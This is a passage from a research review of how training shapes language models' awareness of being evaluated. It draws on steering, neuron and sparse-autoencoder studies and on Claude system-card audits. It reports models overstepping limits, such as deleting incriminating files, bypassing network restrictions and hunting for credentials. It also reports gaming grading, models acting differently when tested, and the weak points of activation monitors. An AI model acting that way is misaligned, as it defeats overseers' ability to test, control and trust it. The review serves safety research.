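Part of the large rotation at SFT could be due to formatting. Olmo's developers removed chat markers from the pretraining data, so the base model has hardly seen the markers in a chat-template prompt, and the researchers read the direction at the last token. The 0.998 also needs to be compared with the stability of directions for unrelated concepts, which Heidari and colleagues don't report. Those directions would be just as stable if DPO and RL changed the whole model very little.

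### How often the models mention a test

To measure verbalized awareness, the researchers sampled three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 0 to 3, where 0 means no sign of awareness, 1 a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 explicit awareness, and 3 an answer that the model changed because of it. In every final model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. The table shows the share of responses with a higher score at each stage of Olmo 3:

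| | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The rate of evaluation awareness rose most clearly with SFT, although the base model answers without writing out its reasoning and so has less opportunity to comment on the situation. RL raised the rate noticeably only in the larger model. Nearly all the scores above 0 were 1s, and some of these hardly reflect the kind of evaluation awareness that would be worrying. For example, when a recruiter in one role-play asked the same question twice, the 32B Think model reasoned that the user might be testing its consistency.

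The rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With a looser prompt and a 0–100 scale, the same judge model, GPT-5.4, scored between 57% and 67% of responses from the post-trained Olmo checkpoints above zero. Heidari and colleagues read 80 responses that the strict judge had scored 0 and the loose judge had scored 75 or more. Only four mentioned an evaluation, and most of the others discussed how to stay in an assigned role. The strict judge was better here, but comparing rates between studies that used different judges would be unwise.

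The direction barely predicts which responses mention a test. The rank correlation between the two scores stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. These results are less damning than they seem, because if only a share p of responses has a score above 0 for mentioning a test, even a perfect predictor can't exceed a rank correlation of about √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.38 for p = 5%. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so they may not have differed much in how test-like they were. The direction is still useless for predicting mentions on MASK, but it might do better on a more varied set of prompts.

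### A stable direction with a growing effect

Heidari and colleagues then steered the models by adding α · m · v to the residual stream at one layer, where m is the average length of the activations at that layer. Negative values of α push toward "test". At α = −1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, which makes the intervention very strong. The average judge score rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the 7B Think model and 0.2 in the 32B Think model. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes produced nothing.

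For the 7B model, the largest effect of steering grew at every stage, from Base through SFT and DPO to Think. For the 32B model, the effect was strongest in Base, dropped after SFT, stayed about the same after DPO and rose again in Think. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the 7B pattern as the general one.

In both model sizes, the direction hardly moved during the RL step from DPO to Think, but steering along it changed the model's responses more after that step. A crosscoder would probably classify such a direction as a shared feature, with nearly identical decoder vectors in both checkpoints, and a search for new directions would miss it. The steering result best fits the account of a trait in which training changes the layers that read a direction. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore include steering along directions that look unchanged.

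I would want two further controls before relying on this, however.

Heidari and colleagues didn't steer with random directions, so the Think models may simply be easier to disturb. They also tried strengths up to 2.4 on the 7B Think model but only up to 1.0 on its predecessors, and the peaks are comparable only at equal strengths.

### Neurons that affect both awareness and refusal

Steering studies of evaluation awareness often measure refusal. Researchers steer a model away from the "test" direction, see it comply with more harmful requests, and infer that it had been refusing because it recognized a test. Audits of production models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, have used similar experiments. But a direction built from contrasting prompts may overlap with the model's refusal direction. Steering would then reduce refusal directly, whether or not the model had recognized a test.

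Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this with individual neurons. A neuron here is one dimension inside an MLP that adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The team collected reasoning in which QwQ-32B mentioned a test while working on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with tools. They compared each neuron's activation in the sentences that mentioned a test with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked all 1.77 million neurons by the size of the difference. They then fixed the top neurons at their average activation outside those sentences.

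Fixing 5,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, nearly eliminated mentions of tests. Across QwQ-32B and three Olmo checkpoints, the rate fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect, and accuracy on general benchmarks held up. The team also steered QwQ-32B with a direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, on AgentHarm and on the harmful requests of SorryBench:

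| QwQ-32B | AgentHarm: mentions a test | AgentHarm: refuses | SorryBench: mentions a test | SorryBench: refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.0% | 31.0% | 9.2% | 59.4% |
| Steering away from "test" | 11.0% | 23.1% | 3.5% | 51.7% |
| 10,000 neurons fixed | 1.5% | 22.3% | – | – |
| 20,000 neurons fixed | – | – | 0.0% | 50.4% |

On AgentHarm, both interventions lowered refusal by about 8 points. Steering lowered mentions of tests by only 3 points, which could be chance, while fixing the neurons lowered them by 12.5. If the model refused mainly because it had written about a test, fixing the neurons should have lowered refusal much more than steering did.

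To see where the drop in refusal came from, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while protecting the refusal direction r (scaled to length 1). If fixing the neurons changes an MLP's output by Δ, they applied

Δ′ = Δ − (r · Δ) r

instead, which leaves the output's component along r as it was. On SorryBench, fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusal by 5.7 points, but by only 2.4 points with this protection. The write to the refusal direction therefore accounts for 57% of the drop, with a 95% interval from 35% to 83%. They attribute another 4% to the missing text about tests, based on the responses that had originally mentioned one. The remaining 39% is an upper bound on the part played by unverbalized awareness, since it also includes any other internal change. The shares were similar for 5,000 and 20,000 neurons.

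Refusal also fell on questions where the responses never mentioned a test. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Fixing only 1,000 neurons sharply reduced mentions of tests but left refusal about the same.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses refusal to measure the effect of evaluation awareness, but they don't prove that the effect is spurious. If some neurons fire because the model has recognized a test, and then push toward refusal, their write to the refusal direction is how awareness makes the model refuse. Protecting that direction would then hide a real effect. One could test for this by giving the model the same harmful request in more and less test-like versions. If the neurons push toward refusal equally in both, they are responding to the harm.

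It is also unclear how much the neurons are involved in recognizing tests rather than producing words about testing. Of 20 highly ranked neurons the team examined, nine mostly promoted words such as "test" and "testing". However, fixing 30,000 neurons did lower the score on a separate probe for unverbalized awareness by 1.98 units before the model had written anything. Fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of that drop isn't specific to the chosen neurons.

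### A model that adds type hints under test

Hua and colleagues' own experiment largely avoids the problem with refusal. They trained a version of Nemotron 49B on synthetic documents stating that evaluators like Python code with type hints (annotations that give each variable's type), while ordinary users prefer simpler code. In a follow-up at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), this model used type hints in about 70% of answers when told it was being evaluated and 12% when told it was in ordinary use. The original Nemotron used them in 11% or 12% of answers in both cases.

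According to Feng and colleagues, Hua's team found that steering toward "deployment" made the model behave as it does in ordinary use, even with an evaluation cue still in the prompt. Overlap with refusal can't explain this, because the task was harmless coding and gave the model nothing to refuse. Such a direction can therefore change how a model responds to a test it recognizes. In QwQ-32B, a similar direction may do this and also affect refusal.

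This defence is limited because Hua and colleagues' training linked evaluations to one behaviour, so the direction could partly represent the instruction to write type hints. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* addresses this with another specially trained model by splitting the usual direction into a "context" part, for recognizing the situation, and a "behaviour" part, for choosing the action. Steering with a context direction produced more of the test-time behaviour without a proportional increase in mentions of tests. The same study also tested Kimi-K2.5, an ordinary open model. One direction changed awareness and harmfulness together, while another reduced harm whether it was used to raise or lower awareness. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of contrasting prompts.

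Researchers can also use type hints to measure awareness that a model doesn't mention. When UK AISI told the model to answer without reasoning, the model almost never mentioned an evaluation, but it still used type hints in about 25% of answers under test and 11% otherwise. In another experiment, the institute discarded and resampled reasoning that mentioned a test until none did, and about half of the resulting answers still had type hints. These effects depended on blunt cues, and small changes to the prompts' wording weakened them considerably.

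### Evaluation awareness over the course of RL

Feng and colleagues also compared three stages of Olmo 3 32B on harmful requests. The model mentioned a test about as often after SFT as after DPO, and substantially more often after RL. The RL checkpoint also had more neurons that distinguished sentences about tests from other reasoning, and those neurons separated the two more strongly. However, the team recorded each checkpoint's activations on its own reasoning, so the neuron differences may only show that RL taught the model to write blunter sentences about tests. Recording all three checkpoints on the same text would settle this.

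Other studies also found that evaluation awareness rises during training. Heidari and colleagues cite one that followed Olmo 3 through its training and found that mentions of tests were negligible in pretraining, rose with SFT, fell with DPO and rose again with RL. They cite another in which extending only the RL stage roughly doubled the rate. This is the clearest evidence that RL is responsible, because the earlier stages were identical. Similarly, OpenAI found that its o3 model's awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during RL that included no such tests. The studies disagree about DPO, probably because they used different prompts and judges.

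Feng and colleagues suggest that a model under RL learns to anticipate what a grader will reward, and that recognizing tests is a by-product. Researchers could examine this inside the model by measuring the direction and its steering effect at many points of one RL run, since the checkpoints already exist. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) ran the same 76 tasks on 16 checkpoints of the 7B Think model, 13 of them from between steps 50 and 1,375 of the RL stage. It measured a different trait, whether models pursue power or resources as a means to other goals. Olmo 3 also has a branch that applies RL directly to the base model, which would show what RL does without SFT on other models' reasoning.

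RL doesn't always make models mention being evaluated. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examines a model trained to scheme, before and after RL that can strengthen behaviour that depends on oversight. An automated judge found signs of evaluation awareness in 6% to 23% of episodes from the untrained base model and a control, but in at most 1% from the schemer and its RL checkpoints. In one environment, a sales task, a separate classifier found no mention of an evaluation in 732 episodes after RL, whether or not the prompt said that someone was monitoring.

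## Evaluation awareness across the training of production models

Olmo 3 answers one prompt at a time during its RL stage. Commercial agents train on much longer tasks, and only their developers have the checkpoints saved during training. Outsiders learn about changes inside these models mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a new model.

The first detailed case is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model for coding and other agentic work released in September 2025. The card reports what was, as far as the company knew, the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's activations.

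### A model that often mentioned the test

Anthropic's automated auditor is a language model that sets up a scenario and interacts with the model under test over many turns. In about 13% of its transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because something looked like a test or a trick. In one, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then reversing it. After the third reversal, Sonnet 4.5 replied that it thought the user was testing it.

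UK AISI reported that an early snapshot mentioned being evaluated, unprompted, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when it asked the models to classify scenarios as tests or real use, the snapshot did about as well as its predecessors, so the ability to recognize a test had probably not improved much. Anthropic thinks that this ability may have been present near the start of post-training, and that the recognition then became more salient.

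This is a problem for safety testing because models that mention a test rarely do anything harmful in it. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the snapshot's low deception rates. Discarding every transcript that mentions a test solves this only if the model always says when it suspects one. The audit therefore looked in the activations for awareness that the model had not put into words.

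### One dictionary for two snapshots

Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the phase after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. They ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on eight sets of text, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and looked for the features that changed most.

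Four of the sets tempt the model to misbehave. They cover blackmail, research sabotage, financial crimes and synthetic honeypots, which are agentic scenarios that would give a misaligned model a motive and an opportunity to do wrong. Two others consist of opinion questions and sycophancy tests. Random chat questions and pretraining documents serve mainly as controls.

Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on the misalignment sets. The table gives the ranks of the four features that the researchers singled out, with a dash for those outside the top ten:

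| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The "fake or suspicious content" feature fires on false statements and invented terms, and makes words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. The feature for machine-generated text fires on boilerplate and nonsense. Feature activations hardly changed on the pretraining documents, so these features had not become more active on all text.

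The same lists contain many features with no obvious connection to testing. A feature for colons in JSON schemas appears in three of the four lists, and the feature that rose most on financial crimes represents sexual role-play. People chose the four features and labeled them by hand. The ranking alone is therefore only moderate evidence that the model became more aware of tests.

Both snapshots share one dictionary, so a feature is the same vector in each. This avoids the difficulty in Shi and colleagues' study, where every checkpoint had its own dictionary. However, even with a stable average error, some features may have changed meaning. The method is good at finding existing directions that became more active, but it could miss new ones, because the dictionary has no entry for a concept that was absent from the snapshot used to train it. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out,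 although Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight".

Some features also became less active on the honeypots and similar tests, most notably one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. The researchers read this as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved, which would mean that awareness of tests doesn't fully explain its behavior on them.

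### Why the prompt-only result matters

On the blackmail, sabotage and financial sets, the averages include the model's responses. If the final model writes that a scenario looks staged, the "fake or suspicious content" feature will probably fire on that sentence. The average would then rise even if both snapshots processed the same text identically, as with the agent that ran into more error messages.

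On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts. Both snapshots read identical text, so the rise in this feature must come from a change in the weights. The model's own remarks about a test can't have caused the rise, because it had not made any yet.

However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, so the final model may have learned to recognize this kind of prompt rather than tests in general. Honeypots in a very different style, again measured on prompts alone, would help distinguish these two explanations.

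### Amplifying the difference between two models

The audit also compared the models' outputs with a technique called logit diff amplification. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. At every step, both models score the possible next tokens for the same text, and the program samples from

logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

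With α = 0 this is the later model, and with α = −1 it is the earlier one. A positive α continues past the later model in the same direction. In terms of probabilities,

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose training raised the probability of starting a response with a remark about a test from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, that option gets a weight of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and all the alternatives together get about 0.98, so the amplified model makes the remark about 9% of the time. Finding an example then takes about eleven samples instead of a hundred.

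The technique comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which tests it on an open model, OLMo 2 1B, before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The test prompt was a harmful request about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before RL and complied in about 1 of 100 afterwards. After 5% of the RL run, the model still never complied in 50,000 attempts with ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25.

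That last rate is four times the fully trained model's, so Goodfire recommends using amplification to discover behaviours, not to estimate how common they are. The right α depends on how far apart the models are. It was 20 in this experiment, because the model had barely changed, and 0.3 for a model fine-tuned partly on bad medical advice.

Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier snapshot, and also the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the amplified model mentioned tests more often, and frequently earlier in the transcript. In one scenario, emails gave the model a chance to alter or delete files in its own interest. Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without commenting on its realism, while the amplified model began by noting that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

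The researchers see such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognize tests it doesn't mention. But amplification would also exaggerate a stock phrase that the model had learned to use in tense situations, even if it hadn't recognized a test. Running the amplified model on real but equally tense requests would show how often it also labels those requests as tests. The published examples and the curve for different values of α compare Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4, so they don't isolate changes within one training run.

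Amplification also had the side effect of making the model blunter. It sometimes opened its reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". The researchers attribute this bluntness to training against sycophancy.

### Inhibiting awareness on the honeypots

Anthropic tested whether these directions affect behaviour by inhibiting 14 vectors, one at a time and at every token, while the final model worked through 100 honeypots. Four of the vectors were the rising features from the table. Six were other features, with themes such as fantasy, living in a simulation, and tests from God. The other four were differences between short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

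Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in over 80% of the honeypots and never took a misaligned action. All 14 vectors significantly reduced these mentions. Several also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1% to 5% of cases and at most in 8–9%. Ten random features reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Unsteered Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots.

A rate of 1% or 2% for a single vector could be due to chance. The maximum rate is much less likely to be, because the random features produced no misaligned action in about 1,000 attempts, assuming each ran on all 100 prompts. These controls had the same length as the other dictionary features, but the four prompt-based vectors varied in length and had no matched control.

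In one honeypot, the model works for a company whose techniques it has been leaking to students. A compliance scan is about to reveal this, but a maintenance window lets the model delete the files without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to delete them and doesn't mention being tested. When the researchers inhibited a vector that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model completed its routine work and then deleted the files.

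The model's ordinary response gave no sign of awareness, yet inhibiting an awareness vector changed its behaviour, which suggests that unstated awareness may have influenced it. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

The vectors might represent good behaviour as well as testing. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad conduct and the features don't appear to encode ethics. But Feng and colleagues found that neurons for talk about tests also affected refusal, which is a reason to be less sure. The "fake or suspicious content" feature raises a similar worry, because it promotes the word "fraud" and many honeypots involve actual fraud. Inhibiting it could make the model less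 alert to wrongdoing, whether or not the model suspects a test. One could check this by asking the steered model to find fraud in ordinary business records.

### Other tests and an earlier snapshot

The effect of inhibition varied a lot between test sets:

| | Mentions a test | Misaligned actions | With inhibition | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
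| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic concludes that awareness explains part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on such tests. The table gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. On the honeypots, the most effective vector closed about three quarters of the gap to Sonnet 4. On research sabotage, a few percent out of more than 40 is probably between 5% and 15% of the gap, even though the model mentioned a test every time. Using the best of 14 vectors exaggerates these shares, but no single vector is likely to remove awareness completely, which understates them.

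The experiment closest to a before-and-after comparison used an earlier snapshot of the same model. That snapshot mentioned tests less often than the final model and occasionally misbehaved without steering. Inhibiting almost any of the vectors eliminated its mentions of tests, and misaligned actions rose more than in the final model, in some cases past Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots.

The final model still behaved better than the earlier snapshot when awareness of tests was inhibited, so training seems to have done more than raise that awareness. If greater awareness were the only cause of the improvement, the two snapshots should have behaved about equally well under inhibition. However, the representation may have grown stronger by the end of training, so that a push of fixed size removed a smaller fraction of it. Mentions of tests survived inhibition more often in the final model, which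 fits this explanation.

The team also inhibited evaluation awareness during 50 of the automated auditor's multi-turn scenarios, using weaker steering because long conversations broke down more easily. Inhibiting the "fake or suspicious content" feature, or the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour clearly more than random features did. In one case, the steered model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and acknowledged that this violated the policy. In another, it continued to maximize a mine's output after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

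In general, the steered models went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue goals of their own. None behaved worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Across the vectors, the less often a model mentioned being tested, the more concerning its behaviour tended to be. One explanation is that an internal recognition of the test produces both the remark and the caution. Another is that writing the remark makes the model more careful, in which case unverbalized awareness would matter much less.

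### Awareness without steering

To find out how much these features matter without steering, Anthropic sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypots and checked whether the four rising features predicted the model's behavior. It used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests too often to leave enough responses that didn't.

The features only modestly distinguished responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't, and they may just have been detecting the words themselves. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. Both effects were weaker but still present when the team used only the prompts.

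The prompt-only result rules out a reaction to the model's own words. But all ten responses to a honeypot share the same prompt and therefore the same feature values, so those values can't explain why the model misbehaved in three attempts and not in the other seven. They can only help to distinguish one honeypot from another, and honeypots that look more fake may differ in many other ways, such as how tempting the offer is. The four features therefore have, at most, a small role in the snapshot's unsteered behaviour.

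### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, repeats the comparison in a section headed "Unsupervised model diffing". This time, the features for fake content are not among the notable increases. On the three agentic misalignment tests, a feature for narrative storytelling rose instead, ranking second on two and eighth on the third. On a test where the developer instructs the model to deceive the user, features for prompt injection (instructions slipped in to override the real ones) rose, ranking second and third.

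The company says the significance of these changes is unclear. It suggests that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as stories or role-play. That would be similar to recognizing a test but might have different effects, since a model could consider harmful actions acceptable in a story.

Inhibition also had less effect than in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used features as well as prompt-based vectors, including some from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts, at a quarter of the average activation length. In the automated audits, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, but random features also increased it, though less. Results on two of the agentic tests did not change. Blackmail rose slightly with some of the chosen vectors but not with random ones. On tests of sycophancy and deception, some awareness vectors made the model behave better, and random vectors sometimes changed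 the scores just as much.

Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness matters less to Opus 4.5's behaviour, although the finished model mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI found that an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned them in only 17.1% of scenarios with reasoning turned on, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The rate rose over the rest of training, so results from an early snapshot can be out of date by the time of release.

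Opus 4.5's training left out the honeypot-like prompts used in Sonnet 4.5's. Awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, perhaps because Opus 4.5 had fewer chances to learn that a suspicious set-up calls for caution. But the two audits used different vectors, strengths and tests, so the comparison between the models is only approximate.

The researchers also checked whether evaluation awareness led Opus 4.5 to hide dangerous abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of biology knowledge. Steering the model to inhibit awareness and refusal did not significantly change its scores on two parts of LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions. This suggests the model was not hiding its ability on those questions, although steering could also have hurt performance slightly and masked a gain.

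### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model given only to selected partners in April 2026, uses an activation verbalizer. This tool generates a plain-language description of the activations at one token. Unlike a probe, it can describe things that nobody thought to look for.

The researchers applied it to the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. A language model then judged whether the description indicated an evaluation. The researchers had already removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, since descriptions of those scenarios would naturally mention it too.

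In the automated audits, 83.0% of turns showed no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness in the verbalizer's description, the model's response or both. Most of that awareness did not appear in the response. As a control, the team examined 465 real internal coding sessions, totaling about 2,700 turns. The verbalizer's descriptions indicated awareness in seven turns (roughly 0.3%), and the model never mentioned a test.

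In one audit, the model played a virtual assistant for a credit union. A customer who wanted to add a beneficiary said that power of attorney wouldn't really be an issue, and focused on what would happen after their death. In its reasoning, the model treated the customer as someone who might be in danger, and it gently offered a crisis line. But the verbalizer described the exchange as an AI safety test. The model's response was good either way, which was fairly typical. Scenarios that produced a lot of unverbalized awareness did not have obviously different alignment scores.

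*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the measurements, divides the 7.6% into 6.5% with only unverbalized awareness, 0.8% with only a mention in the response, and 0.3% with both. The model therefore mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer's descriptions clearly indicated awareness in only about a quarter of those. The researchers read the activations before the response began, so they may have missed cases where the model recognized a test only while writing. Because the method misses many instances, 7.6% could be too low.

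It could also be too high. A verbalizer might produce phrases like "safety evaluation" whenever a conversation is dramatic, because such conversations often are evaluations. This can't be ruled out from the coding sessions, as most of them presumably involved nothing dramatic. Anthropic accepts that spurious awareness could be more common in real, higher-stakes situations. Sessions where a real user is in crisis, or a real agent discovers a crime, would make a better control, but they are rare and private.

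The team also built a conventional probe from prompts that did or did not frame a situation as a test. Its results were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Either at least one of the methods is inaccurate or they measure different things. The card's four detailed examples, including the credit union one, come from transcripts that both methods flagged, which makes them more credible but probably less typical.

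The share also depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. Awareness appeared in 7.6% of turns, but about 29% of conversations contained some unverbalized awareness, because a long conversation has many turns where it can appear. Comparisons between models need to use the same unit, and preferably conversations of similar length.

Steering an early version of Mythos Preview had much the same effects as before. The researchers inhibited the directions for recognizing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a stricter control than random directions, they used vectors built from pairs of neutral sentences, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but it remained below the rates of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

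### Real sessions that look like tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes both awareness of evaluation and reasoning about being graded as significant and not always verbalized. Three weeks later, in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a substantial increase in verbalized awareness over earlier models, to about 6% of audit transcripts. This figure isn't comparable to the 13% for Sonnet 4.5 because the auditor, scenarios and judge had all changed.

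For Sonnet 5, the researchers compared audits with real coding sessions. They sampled 300 tokens from the model's own turns in each transcript, took the highest score on each of three probes and averaged the three scores. The number of tokens was fixed so that longer transcripts wouldn't get higher maximums just because of their length. They also asked the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to have come from a synthetic evaluation. They then calculated how often each measure ranked an audit above a real session.

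The probes and the model's own ratings both worked best on audits where the auditor had invented the scenario and simulated all the tools. Only the ratings could distinguish real sessions from audits that started from real sessions, but they failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment.

Anthropic traces the disagreement to the comparison sessions. To match the audits that started from real sessions, the researchers used the original transcripts, which were off-policy for Sonnet 5. The probes gave these transcripts higher awareness scores than sessions Sonnet 5 produced itself, but the model's ratings of them were lower.

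This is the replay problem in a production audit. G. and Lindsey found that text from another source changes a model's activations, and here it apparently moved them toward "test". The probes may have failed to separate the audits from the real sessions because the real sessions scored too high, rather than because the audits were especially realistic. Using only real sessions that Sonnet 5 produced itself would show which explanation is right. A researcher who replays an old checkpoint's trajectories through a new one could likewise mistake a reaction to unfamiliar text for a rise in evaluation awareness.

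Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because of uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a new measurement of awareness.

### The part that RL played

None of these audits isolates agentic RL. The Sonnet 4.5 comparison is between an early post-training snapshot and the final model, and post-training combined several techniques, including RL from human and AI feedback. Any of these techniques could have strengthened the features for fake content.

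Anthropic used language models to summarize and search a large sample of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour from the later stages of training, which include the period when evaluation awareness emerged. The model's remarks about being tested appeared mainly in environments that presented high-stakes dilemmas to an agent. A smaller review of tests of dangerous capabilities found no such remarks. This pattern would make sense if RL rewarded the model for resisting temptation in artificial scenarios, and recognizing that a scenario was artificial made the rewarded response easier to find.

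Anthropic's explanations concern the content of the training more than the algorithm. For Sonnet 4.5, it suspects the cause was a broader range of harmlessness training, some of it similar to the tests. For Opus 4.5, it points to training that encouraged the model to think about the motives behind a prompt, which could easily have taught the model to consider testing as a motive.

Opus 4.5 also provides the most direct look at activations during RL. The researchers tracked selected features on a sample of its RL transcripts and saw no substantial increase in those for evaluation awareness or deception, even though the model mentioned tests more often as training progressed. They may have selected the wrong features, or most of the sampled tasks may have given the model no reason to suspect a test. Training may also have made the model more likely to mention tests it already recognized. The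 comparison is further complicated because each snapshot wrote its own transcripts, so the mix of transcripts changed over training.

The clearest production result on RL specifically is still OpenAI's finding that o3 became much more aware of alignment tests during RL that included no such tests. That finding isn't based on o3's activations, so it can't show whether RL made the model better at recognizing tests or more likely to mention them.

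## Persistence and environment exploitation in a production coding agent

The closest published attempt to link training, activations and these two traits in a real agent is Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model in which the company also measured unverbalized evaluation awareness. The researchers examined what happens inside the model when it persists past an obstacle or breaks a rule to finish a task. Most of the work used early versions of the model, and the researchers believe the final version does these things less often and less severely.

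Employees who tried the final model noticed most clearly that it kept going when an obstacle should have made it stop and wait for a person. Serious cases were rare. The team ran an automated review of several hundred thousand RL transcripts and found that in about 0.2% of episodes, the model responded to a block by gaining more access than the task allowed. It tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, using the connection to download data that made the task easier. In a few episodes, it retried a failed action hundreds of times despite growing evidence that the action could not work. During internal use, the model tried to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and Anthropic later gave the same figure for Claude Opus 5.

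At a rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 2,000 episodes contains one attempt on average. A single attempt would barely change the average activations, so the researchers needed a way to find the relevant episodes.

### Monitoring activations during RL

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of the model. An automated pipeline then used contrasting pairs of texts to pick out features for concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception and distress. The researchers added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

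At intervals during training, they sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if this maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline discarded clusters where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People reviewed the most worrying clusters that remained.

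This procedure is good for finding cases but not for measuring how common they are. If each of 50 independent features exceeds its threshold in 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts will get at least one flag. A feature's maximum also rises with transcript length, so if episodes get longer during RL, they will produce more flags whether or not the model has changed.

In one flagged episode, the model searched for files about how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria, while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, it decided it could not finish a browser task with the tools provided and found a way to run commands outside them. Features for snooping and bypassing security were active as it did so.

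In a third case, the task required deleting files, but the developers had left out the deletion tool because of a bug, and the model achieved the same effect another way. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but rewarding it could teach the model to disregard restrictions that it represents as moral.

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. In one of the more useful cases, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding agent that had copied from a reference solution left in its repository. Labels chosen in advance are evidently a rough guide to what a probe will detect. For both models, Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used the scores as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave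 in ways that the probes didn't detect.

### What was active when the agent kept going

The most detailed example of persistence comes from a coding session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The environment had no signing credentials, and the model correctly reported this. The user replied that it had managed before, and the model then looked for credentials in increasingly sensitive places.

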